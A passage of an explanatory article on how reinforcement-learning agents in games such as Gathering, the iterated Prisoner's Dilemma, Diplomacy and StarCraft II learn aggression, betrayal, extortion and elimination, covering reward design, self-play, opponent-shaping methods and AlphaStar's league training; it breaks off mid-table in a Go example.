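# Aggression and betrayal learned by reinforcement-learning agents in strategy games

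## What the agents are rewarded for, and what counts as aggression or betrayal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Games suit this method because they have clear rules and a definite result, and a program can lose a million of them with little harm. Researchers have used it to build agents for strategy games, from tiny grid worlds to StarCraft and the negotiation game Diplomacy. Some of those agents attack early, turn on their allies, or keep fighting until an opponent has nothing left.

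The rules of a game may require aggression or betrayal, the reward may encourage it unintentionally, or a designer may have programmed it. When a game can end only with the enemy's destruction, an agent that destroys its enemy provides little evidence about learning. The evidence is stronger if the agent could have won with less force.

### Reward, policy and self-play

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which, at each step, an agent observes a state (in chess, the position on the board), chooses an action (a legal move) and may receive a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability, such as 70 per cent for one move and 30 per cent for another. Training changes the policy only to increase the expected total reward. If the agent gets 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, an honest win and a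 treacherous win earn the same reward. In this outcome-only training, the reward depends on the game's result and not on how the agent reached it.

Rewards of that kind arrive at the end of a game, perhaps thousands of moves after the decisions that earned them. To bridge the gap many agents learn a value function, an estimate of how well a player will do from a given position. In symbols, the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

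$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. One common procedure, temporal-difference learning, nudges the estimate for each position towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next position. Over many games a win at the end therefore raises the estimates for the positions that led to it, including, say, the position just after an attack on an ally.

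The discount can affect how an agent fights. With $\gamma=0.99$ per step and a reward of 1 for winning, a certain win 20 steps away has a value of about 0.82, and the same win 100 steps away about 0.37. The agent will learn to prefer the quicker of two equally safe wins, so a designer may reward haste without having thought about aggression.

Designers also often add smaller rewards during the game on purpose, because a reward at the end gives little guidance at the beginning. This is called reward shaping. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. A bonus for destroying enemy units could similarly teach an agent to destroy them even when that doesn't help it win. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is exactly $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$,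 where $\Phi$ is a score the designer assigns to each position, because these bonuses add up to a constant over the game. Other bonuses can change what the agent learns, so they are the first thing to look for when explaining an agent's aggression.

The agent also needs opponents. In self-play, it improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself, which provides as many games as the computers can run. But the agent learns only how to treat players who behave as it does.

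### One opponent or several

That catch matters much less in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Chess, Go, two-player poker, StarCraft and other games that only one side can win are of this type. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone. If the opponent switches to a different policy, the opponent's result cannot improve, so the first player's result cannot get worse. An equilibrium policy therefore does at least as well against any opponent, including ones it never met in training, as it does against its equilibrium opponent.

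The obvious way to reach that equilibrium through self-play can fail. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) notes that an agent which always trains to beat its latest version may go round in circles, as when paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock comes back. An older method, fictitious play, trains each new version against the average of all past ones. Murphy explains that in finite two-player zero-sum games this average approaches an equilibrium, and the amount a perfect opponent could win from it shrinks to zero. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) states that, with enough computing power and a large enough model, self-play can solve any finite two-player zero-sum game.

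The argument fails when there is a third player. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a small example, presented here with stakes of one point. Players B and C can each attack the other or attack A, and A can relax or defend. An attack on A takes a point if A has relaxed. An attack on B or C takes a point if the victim is attacking A, and if B and C attack each other, the two attacks cancel. If B and C attack each other while A relaxes, everyone scores 0, and this is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by changing alone. But A can still lose if the others change. If B alone switches to attacking A, B takes a point from A and loses one to C, so B still scores 0 while A loses a point. If B and C both switch, each wins a point and A loses two.

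The three scores in that game always add up to zero, so a fixed total does not protect players when there are more than two. *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (2022) describes Diplomacy as a seven-player zero-sum game. The total is fixed, but the label can mislead because any two players can profit together at the expense of the other five. Diplomacy is therefore a mixed-motive game, in which players gain both from cooperating and from exploiting one another.

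Such games can have many equilibria, and there is little reason to expect strangers to play the same one. MacQueen and Wright use a game in which two players each score 1 if they choose the same letter and 0 if they do not. If one agent learns in self-play always to choose *a* and another always to choose *b*, each scores 1 with copies of itself and 0 with the other. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found something similar on the full Diplomacy board, where its self-taught agents seemed to settle into an equilibrium very different from the human one.

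Self-play can still work with several players, and it has produced agents that beat professionals at multiplayer poker. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate. MacQueen and Wright conclude from experiments on a miniature poker game that self-play settles in a region where the game behaves much like a set of separate two-player games. Self-play has no such advantage in Diplomacy, where cooperation is most of the game.

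### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 scoring provinces, called supply centres, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, while twelve start unoccupied. The only luck in the game is the draw for countries.

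Each turn the players talk, usually in private, then secretly write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. All units have equal strength and only one can stand in a province, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. It needs support from another unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength. Anthony and colleagues give an example in which France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders its army in Munich to the same place. The two armies bounce, and neither gets in. If the French army in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont in the same turn, that support fails and the armies bounce again, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out.

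A player may support another player's units as well as its own, and most alliances consist of such support. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) allows players to say anything in negotiation and states that neither talk nor written agreements bind anyone. In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat Diplomacy, players exchange no messages and can signal only through their orders.

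A player who holds 18 of the 34 centres wins outright. The other six may still have 16 between them, so a player can win without eliminating anyone. Games can also end in a draw that all the survivors share equally, or at a fixed date, when a scoring system divides the points.

### Recognising the three behaviours

A **preemptive attack** is an attack made because the attacker expects to be attacked soon. An early attack on a weak neighbour looks the same on the board, so researchers need the attacker's forecast to tell the two apart. Many agents assign probabilities to the other players' next moves, and researchers can log them. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example from Cicero, an agent built to say only what it planned to do. Playing France, Cicero had offered England a truce. When England replied with hostility, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent and sent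 its fleet against Edinburgh. When England agreed to disengage, Cicero withdrew the fleet. The two countries were already fighting, so this resembles preemption but isn't a clear case of it. Researchers can still test for preemption with the same comparison, by removing the threat and checking whether the agent still attacks.

The rules of Diplomacy do not require players to strike first, but the reward may favour it. Orders are simultaneous, so a player who waits for proof of an attack gets it too late. Ties favour the defender, however, which reduces the incentive to strike first. A scripted program that attacks whenever a neighbour masses armies on the border would leave the same record of moves without any learning.

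**Betrayal** is acting against a player after leading them, by words or moves, to expect cooperation. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 249 online games between people, using a test for betrayal that is based on moves and that a computer can apply to game records. Two players counted as friends if they had supported each other in at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts over at least three seasons (a game year has two), with no gap longer than five seasons. The friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, and the betrayer was whoever committed the first. Hostile acts included invading the friend's territory or supporting the friend's enemy. Two units bouncing in an empty province did not count, because allies sometimes arrange a bounce to keep the province vacant.

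By this measure, friendships were about five times as likely to turn hostile as hostile relationships were to turn friendly. The chance of a break was 35 per cent for a friendship two seasons old and 23 per cent for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. The test is strict, and it misses lies told to a player whom the liar has never supported. In an example from Renegade Game Studios, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay, and two German moves fail as a result. Russia has betrayed Germany without attacking, and detecting this requires reading the messages as well as the orders. A player may also betray another without having lied, by making a sincere promise, then changing plans and attacking.

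The rules of Diplomacy come close to requiring betrayal. The publisher, Renegade Game Studios, tells players that they need help to survive but that the winner "must eventually stand alone". However, a game can also end in a shared draw, so allies can stay loyal throughout, and how much a draw is worth to an agent depends on its reward. Some researchers have also built agents specifically to break agreements, to see how other agents cope. These experiments show how betrayal affects a game, but because the betrayal was built in, they aren't evidence that agents learn it.

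**Total elimination** is destroying an opponent completely when the objective could be reached with less destruction. The destruction is easy to spot in a Diplomacy record, because the destroyed power has no supply centres or units left. It is harder to tell whether the winner could have reached its goal otherwise. Where the rules award victory only for wiping out the other side, doing so does not count as total elimination.

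The way designers score a draw can change which attack is best for an agent. In an invented position, five powers survive with 10, 9, 7, 7 and 1 centres, and the leader can capture one more centre, either the last one of the smallest power or one from its nearest rival. If the game is about to end in an equal draw, eliminating the small power raises the leader's share from 20 to 25 per cent, while taking a centre from the rival leaves it at 20. Bakhtin and colleagues instead used sum-of-squares scoring, in which each player's share is proportional to the square of its centres. Under that system, the leader starts with 35.7 per cent, gets 40.3 by eliminating the small power, and gets 42.6 by taking the centre from the rival. A designer who added a bonus for each eliminated power could reverse the order again, and the resulting behaviour would reflect the designer's choice more than the game.

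### When betrayal pays

Suppose a player in an alliance has a 0.20 chance of winning if it stays loyal. If it betrays its ally and nobody retaliates, the chance is 0.30. If the others punish the betrayal, it is 0.10. These numbers are invented, but they show what an outcome-only agent has to learn. Let $p$ be the probability of punishment. Betrayal then wins with probability

$$0.30(1-p)+0.10\,p = 0.30-0.20\,p$$

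which exceeds 0.20 only if $p$ is below one half. With $u$ for the unpunished result, $l$ for loyalty and $c$ for the punished result, the break-even point is $(u-l)/(u-c)$. Harsher punishment lowers it: if a punished traitor never won, betrayal would pay only when $p$ was below one third. So does a better reward for loyalty. If credit for shared draws lifted the loyal player's expected score to 0.25 and left the other two figures alone, the threshold would fall to one quarter.

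Players in Diplomacy mostly punish betrayal by isolating the betrayer. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* (2023) accepts lying as part of the game but warns that players who lie consistently end up without willing allies. An agent can learn this without being told or working out the formula, because its value function reflects the average result of past betrayals. But that average depends on the opponents it trained against. If copies of itself punish three betrayals in ten, betrayal wins 24% of the time and the agent learns to betray. Against people who punish seven in ten, betrayal wins 16% of the time, and the agent would do better to stay loyal.

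## 2017 to 2022: small games in which agents could attack or cooperate

How agents learn to attack is easiest to study in small games, because the researcher controls everything that could make an attack worthwhile. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built two such games for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017).

### Gathering and Wolfpack

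In Gathering, two agents walk around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. An apple grows back some steps after an agent takes it. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. An agent can collect apples without ever firing. Firing earns no reward, so an attack can increase an agent's total reward only by letting it collect more apples.

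Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and treated its rival as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million steps, then measured how often they fired while both were in play. The agents were highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and fired less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. When the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

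For example, suppose a patch yields one apple every four steps and two agents share equally, so each gets 6.25 apples in 50 steps. An agent that removes its rival for those 50 steps gets 12.5, so it comes out ahead if it loses fewer than 6.25 apples while aiming and firing. A longer removal raises the gain. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the rival takes none that the agent could have picked, so removing it brings no gain.

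Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor, which value future rewards more, fired more often, except where apples were so plentiful that no agent had a reason to fire. An agent that stops to shoot gives up apples now for more apples later, so firing is more worthwhile to an agent that values later apples more. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience fired less, apparently because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aiming.

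To find out what kind of game the agents faced, Leibo and colleagues matched policies from the peaceful settings against policies from the violent ones and averaged the scores. When the result was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma: each agent did better by being aggressive whatever the other did, but two peaceful agents did better than two aggressive ones. An aggressive agent facing a peaceful one got the apples to itself. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got. An agent therefore had a defensive reason to fire as well as a greedy one. The firing rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so Gathering is evidence of learned aggression but not clearly of preemptive attack.

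In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and each receives more if both are within that distance. The uncooperative choice is to hunt alone. With larger bonuses for joint captures and a larger distance, the wolves hunted together more. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

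Leibo and colleagues also compared two sizes of neural network. Agents with the larger network fired more in Gathering and hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that a larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. Attacking is harder in Gathering because the agent must track and hit a moving rival, whereas it can pick apples almost without regard to the other agent. Joint hunting is harder than hunting alone in Wolfpack because the agent must coordinate with its partner. The comparison covered only two sizes of a very small network, so it is weak evidence about what more capable agents would do. It does count against a general rule that greater capacity brings more aggression, since the larger network had opposite effects in the two games.

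### Tit-for-tat and learning that looks ahead

The plain Prisoner's Dilemma removes the difficulty of aiming and leaves two actions, cooperate and defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with player A's given first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

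Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other does in that round. If they play once, both defect and get −2, though each could have had −1 by both cooperating. If they play repeatedly, a player can respond to earlier moves. The best-known response is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous through a tournament between strategies.

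Foerster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96. Two tit-for-tat players get −1 in every round, which adds up to $-1/(1-0.96)=-25$. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one:

$$0-2\,(0.96+0.96^2+\dots)=-2\times\frac{0.96}{0.04}=-48$$

The totals for the player in the left-hand column are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
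|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −25 | −51 |
| Constant defection | −48 | −50 |

Tit-for-tat scores one point less than always defecting against a player who always defects, and 23 points more against a player who reciprocates. Defecting once against tit-for-tat and then returning to cooperation also scores worse than steady cooperation, with a total of −25.92 instead of −25. With these payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is better whenever the discount factor is above one half. The same reasoning applies to punished betrayal in Diplomacy, except that here the punishment is certain.

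Independent learners nevertheless ended up defecting. In 50 training runs, pairs of them averaged −1.98 per round, almost the worst possible joint result. Each agent adjusted its policy as if the other's were fixed. A partner that starts with a random policy doesn't reliably punish defection, so defecting earned an extra point per round. Once both agents defected, either would have lost a point by switching back alone.

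Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule and left the reward alone. An agent's policy in their game consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the round before. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the two agents' probabilities, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ for their expected totals. An independent learner moves $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. An agent that uses the new rule, LOLA, first predicts the other agent's next learning step,

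$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. It then tries to raise $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, its own total after the other agent has learned. Its direction of change is approximately

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2 .$$

LOLA adds the term after the plus sign, which multiplies the benefit to agent 1 of a change in agent 2's policy by the influence of agent 1's policy on that change. If agent 1 becomes more likely to defect after a defection, defecting becomes less profitable for agent 2, whose next learning step then moves towards cooperation. That helps agent 1, so the LOLA rule strengthens its tendency to retaliate. An independent learner's update leaves out this benefit of retaliating.

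Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round. By Foerster and colleagues' measure, they played tit-for-tat 81.0 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for independent learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the average fell to −1.17. The method also worked in the Coin Game, where two agents pick up red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Independent learners took every coin, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. That figure dropped to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

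LOLA agents had no built-in concern for their partners, and this showed in the results when one was paired with an independent learner. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the independent learner −1.54. Both did better than two independent learners paired with each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

The LOLA rule also fails badly when each agent expects the other to give way. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, tested it in repeated games of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. LOLA agents learned to go straight, which worked against most learners because they swerved. Against each other, LOLA agents averaged −85.96. *COLA* (2022) describes the underlying flaw, which is that the LOLA rule assumes the opponent is an independent learner even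 when it is another LOLA agent.

### Extortion

Lu and colleagues developed a method, M-FOS, that needs no knowledge of how the other agent learns. It treats the other agent's learning as a game in which each move is the choice of a whole policy. In each of 100 rounds, the M-FOS agent sees both agents' current policies and chooses its own next policy, then the two play and the other agent learns from the result. The M-FOS agent's reward is its total over all 100 rounds, so it can lose early and gain later.

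Against an independent learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the M-FOS agent averaged −0.51 per round and the learner −2.14. A player who always defects can't get less than −2, so the learner did worse than if it had never cooperated. M-FOS agents played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative enough, then alternated between defecting and a policy that exploited its cooperation. The learner adjusted too gradually to keep up. The M-FOS agent learned this sequence without being programmed to follow it. This comes close to betrayal in the sense used for Diplomacy, since one player's moves first taught the other to cooperate. But the learner cooperated out of a trained habit and made no forecast of its partner's moves, so it had no expectation that the M-FOS agent could betray.

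The policy that took advantage resembles extortion, a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortionate player defects just often enough that the other still does best by cooperating. Suppose it defects in one round out of five against a partner who always cooperates. It averages $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 0=-0.8$, and the partner averages $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times(-3)=-1.4$. If the extortionate player's strategy always keeps its margin over −2 at twice its partner's, as it is here, a partner who resists by always defecting averages −2. Lu and colleagues found nearly this relationship when they matched M-FOS with an agent that always computed its best reply to the next policy, and M-FOS averaged −0.71. Extortion works because the victim keeps giving its best reply. A partner that understood the extortionate player could change its policy might refuse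 to cooperate until that player changed it.

M-FOS agents also exploited LOLA agents, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations. When they were trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the scores were −1.03 and −1.02, close to mutual cooperation. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS both ways and reported the better score in each match.

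Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 against each other and mostly played tit-for-tat. Training from scratch was unstable, so Lu and colleagues started each agent against independent learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. In the Coin Game, an M-FOS agent scored 44.26 to an ordinary PPO agent's −24.62, while two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. Agents trained on the same reward thus exploited a partner that could be exploited and cooperated with one that could retaliate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Foerster and Leibo, lists extortion among the ways AI agents with different goals could come into conflict.

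### Rewards that count other players

A designer can also put other players' results into the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Agent $i$, one of $N$, receives

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

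where $r_i$ is its ordinary reward and $e_i$ a running total of its recent rewards. The $\alpha$ term is a penalty for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the $\beta$ term is a penalty for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. Their best results came with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$.

Groups of five agents played two games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to remove waste from the water supply, and an agent earns nothing for cleaning. In both games, an agent can fine another with a beam that takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter.

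In Harvest, one envious agent in a group of five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the agents that took too many. In an invented example where one agent has lately earned 10 and the other four nothing, the formula gives each of the four a penalty of $5/4\times10=12.5$ for being behind. Fining the leader lowers an agent's own reward by 1 but takes away the leader's advantage, so an envious agent is better off doing it. The aggression came from the designers' own formula, and Hughes and colleagues report that the fines consumed a huge share of what the group earned. In Cleanup, envy did not help, but groups of five guilty agents did well without such losses, with two of the five regularly cleaning.

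McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different formula, social value orientation, which comes from psychology. It expresses how a group's rewards are split as an angle,

$$\theta=\arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right),$$

and subtracts a penalty in proportion to the gap between $\theta$ and a target. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° calls for equal shares, and 90° is purely altruistic. If an agent earns 4 while the others average 1, the angle is about 14°, so an agent with a 45° target pays a penalty. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest. Equality runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

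| Target angle | HarvestPatch: group reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniformly altruistic populations earned much more than selfish ones but divided the rewards very unevenly. Most agents worked for the others, while a few specialised in collecting the apples. Mixed populations avoided this inequality and did best in Cleanup. The selfish agents fired their beams constantly at the start of training, then learned to stop without learning to cooperate. Selfish agents in Gathering had learned to keep firing. The rewards explain the difference, because a hit in Gathering won the shooter more apples, whereas fining another agent only lost the shooter a point.

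McKee and colleagues did not test their altruists against selfish outsiders. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since cooperation through guilt needed nearly the whole group to share it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit a player in every round if that player's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Against a cooperator, the player's reward is −2 for cooperating and −3 for defecting, and against a defector it is −3 and −4. The player therefore always cooperates, and a partner who always defects gets a payoff of 0 each round and leaves the player with −3. The same partner can exploit a tit-for-tat player only in the first round.

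In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine environments of this kind and used the payoffs of cooperators and defectors to check that each one was a social dilemma. One version of Harvest qualifies the lesson of Gathering, because firing can also protect a resource from overuse. The apples are in rooms with a single entrance, and an agent can guard a room by hitting intruders with its beam. The number of shots is therefore a poor measure of selfishness in that game.

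Guo and colleagues also included reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest among the others. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so the defector's reward after the exchange changes by $s-2(1-s)=3s-2$. The agent cooperates if it keeps less than two thirds of its reward, but then it also cooperates with defectors.

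*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (July 2026) combines altruism and fairness in one reward. The Prisoner's Dilemma again shows why that might help. Suppose the player whose reward is the sum of both payoffs also receives an envy penalty of $\alpha$ for each point by which it falls behind. Against a defector, cooperating now brings $-3-3\alpha$ and defecting still brings −4, so the player defects if $\alpha$ is above one third. Against a cooperator, it still cooperates. Such a player resists exploitation, but two of them can get stuck defecting against each other, because neither gains by being the first to stop.

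## 2019 to 2026: StarCraft and other games that only one side can win

Both players can do well in Gathering and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In StarCraft II, Go and Stratego, one side's win is the other's loss, so a player has no ally to betray and no shared resource to protect. A player can still attack early or destroy more than a win requires. Self-play also has a stronger theoretical basis in these games than in games with three or more players.

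### How AlphaStar learned

StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and sees the enemy only near its own units. A player who loses every building loses the game, so destroying the enemy's base is not evidence that an agent has learned to prefer elimination. Players do choose when to attack. They can build workers first and fight later with a larger army, or build soldiers and fight at once. In an all-in attack, a player commits almost everything to one assault and usually loses the game if it fails.

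*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the game. AlphaStar received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so a quick win was worth no more than a slow one.

AlphaStar could not have learned much from that reward alone, because it had about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and the game's result came thousands of steps later. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained a policy to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22 per cent of the rankings, and refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Reinforcement learning started from that policy and kept two ties to human play. The first was a penalty whenever the agent's action probabilities departed from those of the imitating policy,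 which served as an anchor policy.

The second was a set of extra rewards for following a human plan. The researchers took two things from each recorded game: the player's build order (the first 20 buildings and units) and a summary of everything the player had used. In training, a main agent received a plan from a random human game and earned more reward the more closely it followed the plan. The researchers measured closeness to the build order by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. Each type of extra reward was active with 25 per cent probability.

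In a simplified set-up with one map and one match-up, an agent trained without any human data rated 149, while one trained with all the human data rated 1,540. On this scale, a bot that never acts rates 0 and the game's very easy built-in bot rates 418. An early attack by AlphaStar may therefore come from learning what wins games, from habits in the recorded human games, or from the bonus for copying a plan drawn from a game in which a human attacked early.

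### The league and its exploiters

Self-play alone produced a strong agent that tended to forget how to beat its earlier versions. In the simplified set-up, its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46 per cent over training, compared with 71 per cent for an agent that also practised against its past versions. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a league of agents for 44 days, regularly adding frozen copies of the learning agents as opponents. The league produced almost 900 players.

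The league had twelve learning agents, four for each of StarCraft's three races: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents were the ones meant to play against people. Each main exploiter played only against the main agents and their past versions. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from the imitating policy. The league exploiters searched for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter needs only one plan that works against its opponents, rather than general skill at StarCraft, and Vinyals and colleagues write that exploiters may quickly find specialist strategies that are themselves easy to exploit.

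An all-in attack is a natural plan of that kind, and a small invented game shows why. One player either attacks early or builds up slowly. The other either plays greedily, spending everything on growth, or keeps a guard at home. The table gives the first player's chance of winning:

| | Opponent is greedy | Opponent is guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Early attack | 80% | 30% |
| Slow build-up | 40% | 60% |

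Against an opponent that is always greedy, the best reply is to attack early in every game. Against one that always keeps a guard, the best reply is never to do so. At the equilibrium, the first player attacks early with a probability $q$ that leaves the opponent no better off with either choice:

$$0.8q+0.4(1-q)=0.3q+0.6(1-q)$$

This gives $q=2/7$, so a player that nobody can exploit still attacks early in about 29 per cent of games. An agent that always attacks early has probably found an opponent that doesn't guard against it, and its record depends on that opponent as much as on the agent.

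Main agents met such attacks often, because of the way the league chose their opponents. Half of a main agent's games were against past players of the league, and the probability of drawing a particular player $B$ was proportional to

$$(1-P[\text{the agent beats } B])^p$$

where $p$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Take $p=2$ and four invented opponents, which the agent beats 100, 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. The weights are 0, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the hardest opponent fills 71 per cent of these games. If it wins by attacking early, the main agent practises against early attacks until it can stop them, and then the weight falls towards zero. With an even choice among the four, that opponent would fill only a quarter of the games.

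In the AlphaStar league that DeepMind presented in January 2019, agents at first favoured risky early rushes, such as those with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars, but dropped them as training went on. In the later league, the exploiters tried new mixtures of units faster than the main agents did, but the main exploiters performed worse as training continued. The main agents improved against separate test agents trained to follow particular human strategies, and Vinyals and colleagues conclude that the main agents grew harder to exploit. In the simplified set-up, their measure of how well the whole league resisted exploitation was 6 per cent with main agents alone, 35 per cent with main exploiters added and 62 per cent with both kinds of exploiter.

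Exploiters might also have failed because they were not very good at finding weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, gave exploiters specific goals to pursue and report that these exploiters were much better than AlphaStar's at spotting weaknesses in the main agent and the league. The published curves also do not show how often anyone attacked early, because they chart ratings, win rates and the units that agents built, but not when armies set out. The evidence supports the narrower claim that early all-in attacks appeared while opponents were weak against them and became less common as defences improved.

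AlphaStar played people under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Its ratings were 6,275 with the Protoss race, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which placed it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest league. The imitating policy had averaged 3,699, above 84 per cent of players, and training to win accounted for the difference. Because opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, they could not study its habits, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

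The agent was also limited to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Some earlier StarCraft bots issued tens of thousands of actions a minute, fast enough to win an early fight by controlling their soldiers better than any person can. The limit made the success of an early attack depend more on strategy than on speed.

### Winning, and winning by more

AlphaStar's final reward did not depend on the size of the win. Its designers could instead have rewarded it for every building still standing at the end or every enemy unit destroyed, and designers of air-combat agents face the same choice. The effect of this choice is easier to see in Go, where players already count territory. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, was rewarded only for winning. A program rewarded this way will give up territory to make a lead safer. In 2017 AlphaGo won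 the first game of its match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by half a point, the smallest margin possible.

Two invented positions show what a reward for margin would change. In the first, the agent is slightly ahead late in the game. A quiet move wins by 2 points in 95 cases out of 100 and loses by 2 in the others. An invasion of the opponent's territory wins by 20 points in 80 cases and loses by 5 in the other 20. In the second position, the agent is behind. The quiet move certainly loses by 3 points, while the invasion wins by 1 point in 20 cases and loses by 30 in 80. The expected rewards are:

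| | Win reward (+1 or −1) | Margin reward (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, quiet move | 0.90 | 1.8 |
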